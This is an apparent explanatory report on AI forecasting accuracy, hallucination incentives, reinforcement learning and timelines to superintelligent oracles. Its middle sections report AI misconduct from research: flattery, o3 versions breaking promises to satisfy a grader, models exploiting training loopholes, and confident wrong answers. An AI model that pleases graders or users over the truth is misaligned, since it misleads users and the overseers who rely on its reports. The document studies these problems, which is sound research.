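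The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same questions to people and bots at the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. For its spring tournament, Metaculus picked those ten by their results on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, so the bots didn't get onto the team through luck on the questions that counted. The bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals was:

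| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of professionals with a team of bots on the 99 questions both answered in the spring season. The uncertainty in the bots' score relative to the professionals ran from −4.87 to +2.37, where zero means the teams did equally well, so the bots could have been clearly worse or somewhat better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller gap in the summer, again too uncertain to show which team was ahead. The best individual professionals still did better than the bots, taking the top four places on a combined leaderboard. Professionals held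 six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Choosing the right bots makes a large difference. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, so someone who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record could do much worse than the parity results suggest.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the experienced forecaster de Neufville (2026) withdraws his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system finished third in Metaculus's spring cup. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first.

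A few people believe that AI is already well past parity. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes two startup founders Alexander met. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and the other claimed to have a system that was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. Such profits would be strong evidence if the firms had been chosen in advance, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences.

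Judging by the evidence from Metaculus, AI forecasters are about as good as a team of ten professionals and clearly not far better. They fall well short of the definition of a superintelligent oracle, although chance may prevent any forecaster from meeting it on this kind of question.

### Guessing and false answers

A forecaster can express doubt by giving a probability near 50%. A model answering an ordinary question can say that it doesn't know, but training has often discouraged this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training.

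Pretraining creates errors because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training and testing could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes says "I don't know".

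Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose the user wants an answer only if the model is more than t confident. A wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points, and a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure has an expected loss of 0.6 points if it answers and should decline.

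OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini if only right answers count. But it gave almost three times as many false answers, so a user who couldn't check them would be much better off with GPT-5-thinking-mini.

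Some tests have since changed their scoring. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions that deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and deducts none for declining to answer. Only three of the models in the original comparison scored above zero. All the models in that comparison are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The change in scoring may matter more, because it gives developers who compete on such a test a reason to train models to decline questions they would probably get wrong.

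Chatbots that score better on general knowledge can still answer practical questions badly. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

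Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the website. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Answering these questions required no discovery. Election offices publish the answers, and a competent clerk in the right office would rarely get them wrong. But unlike a mathematical proof, election rules differ from place to place and change between elections. A model that draws on an old page in its training data, or finds the page for a neighboring county, can confidently give an answer that is outdated or true only somewhere else.

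A voter who doesn't know the right answer also gets no warning when a chatbot is wrong, because its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. The voter could look the answer up on the election office's website, which takes about as long as asking the chatbot. Williams raises the possibility that AI could go on solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. The voting test is a small piece of evidence for that, though it measured consumer chatbots, which may not be their makers' strongest systems.

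| Subject | Best evidence | Above the best human experts? | Can a user tell right from wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP | Yes on several famous problems, usually with people guiding the work; reliability unknown | Yes, if there is a formal proof and experts have checked the statement |
| Puzzles with an exact record | The elliptic-curve seeds | Yes in this case | Yes, by running the generator |
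| Questions from expert examinations | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Broader than any one expert; no evidence of being better than specialists in their own fields | Often only with expert help |
| World events | A gap of 0.26 points on Metaculus in summer 2026 | About equal to a team of ten professionals | Not for a single forecast; over many, by keeping score |
| Local and changing facts | 14% of chatbots' answers on voting logistics wrong or outdated | No | Only by looking up the official source |

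## How much agency current answering systems have

A voter who can't check a chatbot's answer has to hope that it is the chatbot's best estimate. A chatbot that had learned to please people might instead give an answer the voter would rather hear, and write it just as fluently. Training largely determines which kind of answer the voter gets, and developers of the best current systems use several kinds of training that reward outputs for their effects.

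### What each stage of training adds

In pretraining, nothing the model writes has any effect, because the text it learns to predict already exists. The model may still imitate the goals of the people who wrote that text. A base model that continues a salesman's letter will write a sales pitch, but it will continue the skeptical customer's reply just as readily, so it has no lasting goal of making the sale.

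Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) divides the reinforcement learning that follows into three kinds. Alignment training rewards responses that human raters approve of. Reasoning training rewards right answers to checkable problems, and the model learns to write a private chain of thought before it answers. Agentic training rewards the model for completing tasks that involve using software and dealing with people over many steps.

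Reasoning training is easier to reconcile with an oracle than training on raters' approval or on completing tasks. The answer to a mathematics problem is the same whoever reads it, so the reward doesn't have to depend on how the answer affects anyone. The other two kinds of training reward a system for its effects on a person, a computer, or the world outside the computer. It therefore matters whether a system needs all three kinds to answer well.

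### Whether good answers need reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained version.

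To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and training happens to reward solutions to the first. The trained model might then solve the first problem in 60% of attempts but lose the rare line of reasoning that solved the second.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success on one attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts | 99% | 50% |

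In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, average success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, and found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites other work that also found that reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs and changes only a small subset of its parameters.

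If reinforcement learning mostly helps a model choose among solutions it could already produce, another way of choosing might work just as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes one that needs no further training. Roughly, it raises the probability of each complete answer to a power before picking one. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On a single attempt, base models using this method did about as well as reinforcement-trained ones, and sometimes better. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two more recent base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, can solve difficult tasks without worked examples but seldom succeed, so a single attempt would usually miss this ability.

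Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reply that the limit comes from how developers usually do reinforcement learning. The standard method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread of rewards

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, which is most likely with the hardest problems, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

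As a remedy, Cai and colleagues showed the models a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of their ability, then continued reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. The share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the models got the new ideas by imitating text, which is how a predictor learns. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that small models could solve new problems after training on a stronger model's written solutions.

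These results suggest that a pure predictor can do more than its everyday answers show, at least when something like a proof checker can pick out its good attempts.

The distinction between new ability and better reliability also breaks down for long tasks. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a base model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 99.9% per step, the model will complete the proof 37% of the time. For a proof of 10,000 steps, the base model would need more attempts than anyone could run. Reinforcement learning could thus make a hopeless problem solvable without teaching the model any new kind of step.

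The base models in these experiments also aren't pure predictors of human writing. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models, which Yue and colleagues mostly used, partly on material that earlier chat models had generated. Companies don't release base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how often the base model of a system like Claude would have found the ideas in a major proof. Something has to make the base model choose well at every step, and reinforcement learning on checked answers is the method that developers know works at that scale.

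### The same test with and without tools

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 39% with them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 40% and 53% for Claude Opus 4.6. Tools added about 13 points both times, but the newer model without tools did as well as the older one with them. On this test, going without tools was equivalent to losing about seven months of progress. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures the effect of access to tools rather than of training in their use.

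An oracle can still use some tools, since searching a fixed library or running a calculation has practically no effect on the outside world. But learning to search well might require the kind of practice that produces agents. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a system must first look up the director and then use the name in a second search. It can't do this in separate attempts of one search each, however many it makes.

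Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained one 7-billion-parameter chat model in two ways on the same 200 questions. One version imitated expert searches, and the other earned a reward for each right answer. They then counted how many of 100 questions of each type the models could solve at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search per attempt:

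| Questions | Starting model | After imitating experts | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents to solve problems they couldn't solve before, but their evidence is thin. On the dependent searches, the model could solve five new questions after reinforcement learning and could no longer solve one. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The model also gained three mathematics questions and lost three, although its training included no mathematics. The evidence that reinforcement learning works better than imitation is stronger. On the dependent searches, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the model trained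 by imitation couldn't, and the reverse happened once.

Zhai and colleagues traced most of the improvement to how the model used what it found, not what it searched for. That is encouraging for oracles, because drawing the right conclusion from a document is part of answering. A developer could perhaps train that skill on documents that people or simple code had already collected.

### Flattery

If a doctor writes, "I think it's drug B, am I right?", a rater who shares the doctor's view will tend to prefer a reply that agrees, and training then strengthens agreement. Bengio gives flattery as an example that most users have seen, since text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true.

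Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that human raters, and models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company believed this happened partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

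Approval can't be the whole explanation, though. Another group at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models echoed a user's stated views about as often before training on human ratings as afterward. People often agree with each other in writing, so a predictor may echo a user because agreement is a likely continuation. That would be an error for an oracle, but it wouldn't mean the model had chosen its answer to please the user.

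### Answers aimed at the grader

Reasoning training replaces the human rater with a program that checks answers, which removes the reward for flattering people. A model could still learn to aim for answers the program will accept instead of answers that are right. These are the same answers whenever the program is correct, so ordinary tests can't show which aim the model has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader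 rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no behavior to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues gave the models the information through training because a model that reads it in a question may suspect it is being tested. They also gave the parties conflicting preferences. In early trials, models told that one authority preferred a style of code inferred that other authorities preferred it too, so nobody could tell which authority the models were following.

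Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what the grader supposedly wanted, even when OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 programming tests that measured harmless choices of coding style. The tendency to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or European law rose on average during training, though by different amounts on different tests. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the results changed little during training, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive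 to the documents in general.

To check the method, the team trained three other models, each to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

The experiment covered only programming tasks and used unreleased versions of an OpenAI model that is now more than a year old. Safety training might remove the tendency or might only hide it. But Højmark and colleagues describe signs of the tendency in newer models. During training, the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 increasingly represented how easy each task was to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on four kinds of task with built-in loopholes often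 learned to exploit them without being told to.

### Why varied training may favor pleasing the grader

Developers train models on many kinds of task to teach them general skills instead of tricks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, this variety also favors seeking reward, because that strategy works on every task.

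As a simplified example, suppose each round of training doubles the weight of any strategy that earns reward. A trick that works on only one task starts with 1,000 times the weight of a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. After 20 rounds on that task, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the trick still has 1,000 times the weight. If the 20 rounds are instead spread over 20 tasks, each with its own trick that starts at the same weight, each trick's weight doubles only once. The general strategy's weight doubles 20 times and ends up about 500 times that of any single trick.

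In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking likewise becomes dominant if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

Honestly trying to solve the problem also works on every task, however, so task variety should favor it too. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. If the grader were always right, training would favor neither strategy, and which one a model learned would depend on which was more common or easier to learn at the start. More accurate graders would therefore help, but they may be hard to build for questions that experts can't answer.

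### Habits, imitation and goals

Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand, much as people say that a plant seeks sunlight. He means that a system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever earned reward. A skeptic can accept this and still doubt that the model has anything worth calling a goal. The model might just have many habits that fit its training tasks, or it might be imitating the cunning AI systems that people write about.

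Researchers who worry about reward-seeking accept part of this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembling a drive to do well in training and tests. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models with such drives as far from certain to arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to defy instructions.

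The o3 results are hard to explain as a fixed habit of breaking promises, because the rate fell from 87% to 9% when the grader supposedly rewarded something different. The model could still have learned to imitate a system that serves its grader, but that would make little difference to someone relying on its answers.

A defender of Scientist AI proposed a test for telling oracles from agents. The later version of o3 also fails a closely related test, because its behavior changes with what it has learned about the scoring. It is therefore an agent, at least on those tasks, but it seems to aim only for a good score on the current task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, and their experiments provide no evidence of a plan that continues from one conversation to the next.

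Even a narrow aim could make a superintelligent oracle unreliable. A model that aims for a good score has a reason to be accurate only when it expects the grader to notice mistakes. On a question too hard for any expert, a convincing but false answer might score as well as the true one.

### How far Scientist AI has got

LawZero was still developing its alternative in late 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), a favorable article from November, reports that the nonprofit plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first monitor other companies' agents and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. That would test whether its judgments are honest and calibrated in one area, but not whether the same design can answer questions in every subject as well as the best language models.

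LawZero's published work so far is mostly theory. One experiment on its research page used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could tell easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers sometimes use one such disturbance in training and another in ordinary use, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. The experiment doesn't test whether a predictor trained on rewritten records gives good answers.

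LawZero's funding has grown quickly. It launched with US$30 million and had raised over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada (Riehl, 2026). NVIDIA donated computing resources in July. Clera, a startup directory, lists LawZero as having 11 to 50 employees, but the entry also gives the 2025 funding total, so the staff may have grown since.

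Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in 2025, cost xAI about US$490 million. The new government money comes to roughly US$200 million if LawZero receives all of it, less than half of that estimate. LawZero also has to pay researchers and run two offices. It can test its ideas on smaller models, but it can't afford to test them at the largest scale unless a government or a big company pays for a much larger run.

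### Science and choice

The large companies have the computing power, but their customers pay for agents. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code, its programming agent, was earning revenue at a rate of over US$2.5 billion a year, more than double the rate at the start of that year. Each month, that is about as much as the two governments have promised LawZero in total.

Developers could make their question-answering systems less agentic now. They could stop rewarding models for users' approval, leave out training on long tasks, and limit tools to searching and calculating. The evidence on tools suggests that the loss in answer quality would be noticeable but modest. Companies have little reason to make these changes, because they would have to either train a separate model for answering questions or sell one that is worse at the work customers pay most for.

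These choices wouldn't produce a system with no goals, because the training that makes models good at hard problems can also teach them to aim for a high score from the grader. Researchers don't yet know how to train that ability without risking that goal. Scientist AI is one proposed solution, but nobody has shown that a predictor trained that way can match the answers of models trained by reinforcement learning. This part of the gap is a scientific problem that would remain even if every company wanted to build an oracle.

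## Forecasts of when, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Hardly anyone forecasts when researchers will solve that problem. Most published forecasts are about agents, general AI or the economy. The few that mention oracles come from Metaculus, which also compares bots with professional forecasters.

One Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks how long after the first weak AGI the first superintelligent oracle will arrive. In late October 2025, the median forecast among 240 forecasters was 22.4 months, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 5 to 159 months. A similar question, casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), covers superintelligent AI of any kind and had a median of about 33 months. In autumn 2024, 149 people answered Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed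 before a general superintelligence?*, giving a median probability of 77% that the oracle comes first.

Metaculus counts a single system as weak AGI if it passes four tests. It must hold a convincing text conversation with judges, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. This is an odd starting point, because a system that had proved famous theorems still wouldn't count until somebody had tested it on the game and announced the result.

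The criteria also differ from what the names suggest. To count as superintelligent AI, a system must match the best people at any task people could do in 2021, including sports, or design machines that can. An oracle needs no physical skills, which probably explains its shorter median. Judges could compare an oracle's answers with those of experts, but establishing that it has no goals would be much harder, so it makes sense to read the 22.4 months as a forecast of superhuman answers from any kind of system. The 77% is then unsurprising, because a machine that can do everything can also answer questions.

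The forecasts for longer waits are inconsistent, though. Forecasters gave the oracle a 25% chance of taking more than 159 months, but gave superintelligent AI of any kind a 25% chance of taking more than 135 months. A machine that gives superhuman answers should arrive no later than one that can do everything. Perhaps the two questions attracted different forecasters, or perhaps some forecasters think nobody will build a system that only answers questions.

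### Why the medians don't add up to a date

In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was September 27, 2027. Adding 22.4 months gives August 2029, but that isn't the median forecast for an oracle.

Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, and the step from there to an oracle is also equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. Each median is 2 years, so the naive total is 4. If the two waits are independent, the nine equally likely totals are

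2, 3, 3, 4, **10**, 10, 11, 11, 18

and the median is 10 years. If instead the two waits are always equally long, the only possible totals are 2, 4 and 18, and the median is 4 after all. So the answer depends on whether whatever delays weak AGI would also delay the oracle, which Metaculus doesn't ask.

The actual distributions are very wide. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 3% chance that the oracle would arrive within a day of weak AGI and a 15% chance that it would take more than 30 years. If the length of the wait doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, a rough calculation with the October 2025 distributions moves the median date for the oracle from 2029 to the early 2030s.

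Adding medians can put events in the wrong order. It gives July 2030 for superintelligent AI of any kind, but Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) appeared alongside a Metaculus median of June 2033 for the first general AI, a less demanding milestone. All these values are also more than a year old, so they don't reflect what AI did in mathematics in 2026.

### What named people expect

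Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, give dates for AGI rather than superintelligence. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's latest estimate, and in November Digg reported Legg's. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, while Legg's "Minimal AGI" only has to do what people can typically do.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid progress, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. It also quoted Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Some of the same team now publish regular forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast two kinds of AI. The first is so good at research that a company would rather lose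 all its human researchers than do without it, and the second is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The second is close to a superintelligence, but it would do the work itself instead of advising on it as an oracle would.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these dates are somewhat too early. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover requires agents, so Christiano's warning is almost the opposite of a forecast of oracles.

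Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new methods slowly. This forecast is compatible with someone building a superintelligent oracle soon, since a company could have one for years before most hospitals changed how they work.

Surveys of experts give much later dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites one in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116, and another in which superforecasters gave 2081 as the corresponding year for AGI. But in the researchers' survey, from 2023, the corresponding year for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The survey's two dates are 69 years apart for nearly the same ability, so neither deserves much weight.

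| Who and when | Forecast | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 22.4 months from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle | Oracle |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | General ability |
| Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | General ability |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 | Agents |
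| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "but not so far under" | Agents |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | General ability |
| LeCun, February 2026 | No superintelligence within two years, possibly none in his lifetime | General ability, including physical skills |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades of gradual change | Economic effect |
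| AI researchers, 2023 | All jobs automated by 2116, at even odds | Economic effect |

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts that various groups had made since early 2025. Many came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include AI experts and, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and could therefore score himself on some of the same questions.

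| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
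| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. This is some evidence against the argument, made by the commenter who cited the surveys, that company leaders' incentives make their statements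 weak evidence.

Todd isn't a neutral judge. His March 2025 article argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he writes a newsletter about AGI. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own failures, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His prediction of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too optimistic.

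Several of the errors in the table share a cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so he and everyone else who hedged this way underestimated progress on several questions. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem.

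Another set of forecasters did much better on FrontierMath, one of the same tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 13 points too low on computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. They still tended to underestimate progress, but often only modestly.

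### Predictions that failed in both directions

Sceptics have often been wrong about particular tasks. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". In 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do on school mathematics competitions and on multiple-choice exams in many subjects. A year later, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

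Optimists have an equally long list of failed forecasts. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis by the following year. Radiologists are still in demand, and driverless taxis still operate only in certain places. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five famous predictions. It marked four as missed, including Hinton's radiology forecast and a different one by Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so it probably exaggerates how often optimists are wrong.

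Many of the optimists' failed forecasts were about jobs and products, while many of the sceptics' were about tests. Hinton was predicting what AI would be able to see in a scan, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility, so even perfect answers about scans wouldn't have removed the job in five years. In 2025 Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks that was right.

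Some forecasting records show no bias. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school essay. In 2023, before the recent acceleration, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the researchers had got the overall pace of progress about right.

Forecasters on both sides tend to be too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the result. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. Group forecasts can also change a lot. Lifeboat reports that Metaculus forecasters once expected weak AGI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had expected in early 2020. By October 2025 they had settled on a later date, autumn 2027.

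### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on whether AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement was an index that combines many tests, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to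 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

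A doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, while better algorithms make each unit of it go up to six times as far. Together these give 24-fold growth. To make two years' progress in one, a company needs

24 × 24 = 576-fold growth

If its computing power still grows only fourfold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 144, which would previously have taken about 2.8 years. Cotra (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 years, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

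Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She then considers how much faster the researchers themselves must work. They need computers for experiments as well as time to think. In a simple model that weights the two equally,

research speed = √(labor × experiment computing)

If the amount of computing stays the same, researchers need to work four times as fast to double the speed of research, and nine times as fast to triple it. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra raises her estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up from internal models. The two figures roughly agree, which is encouraging, but her inputs are uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

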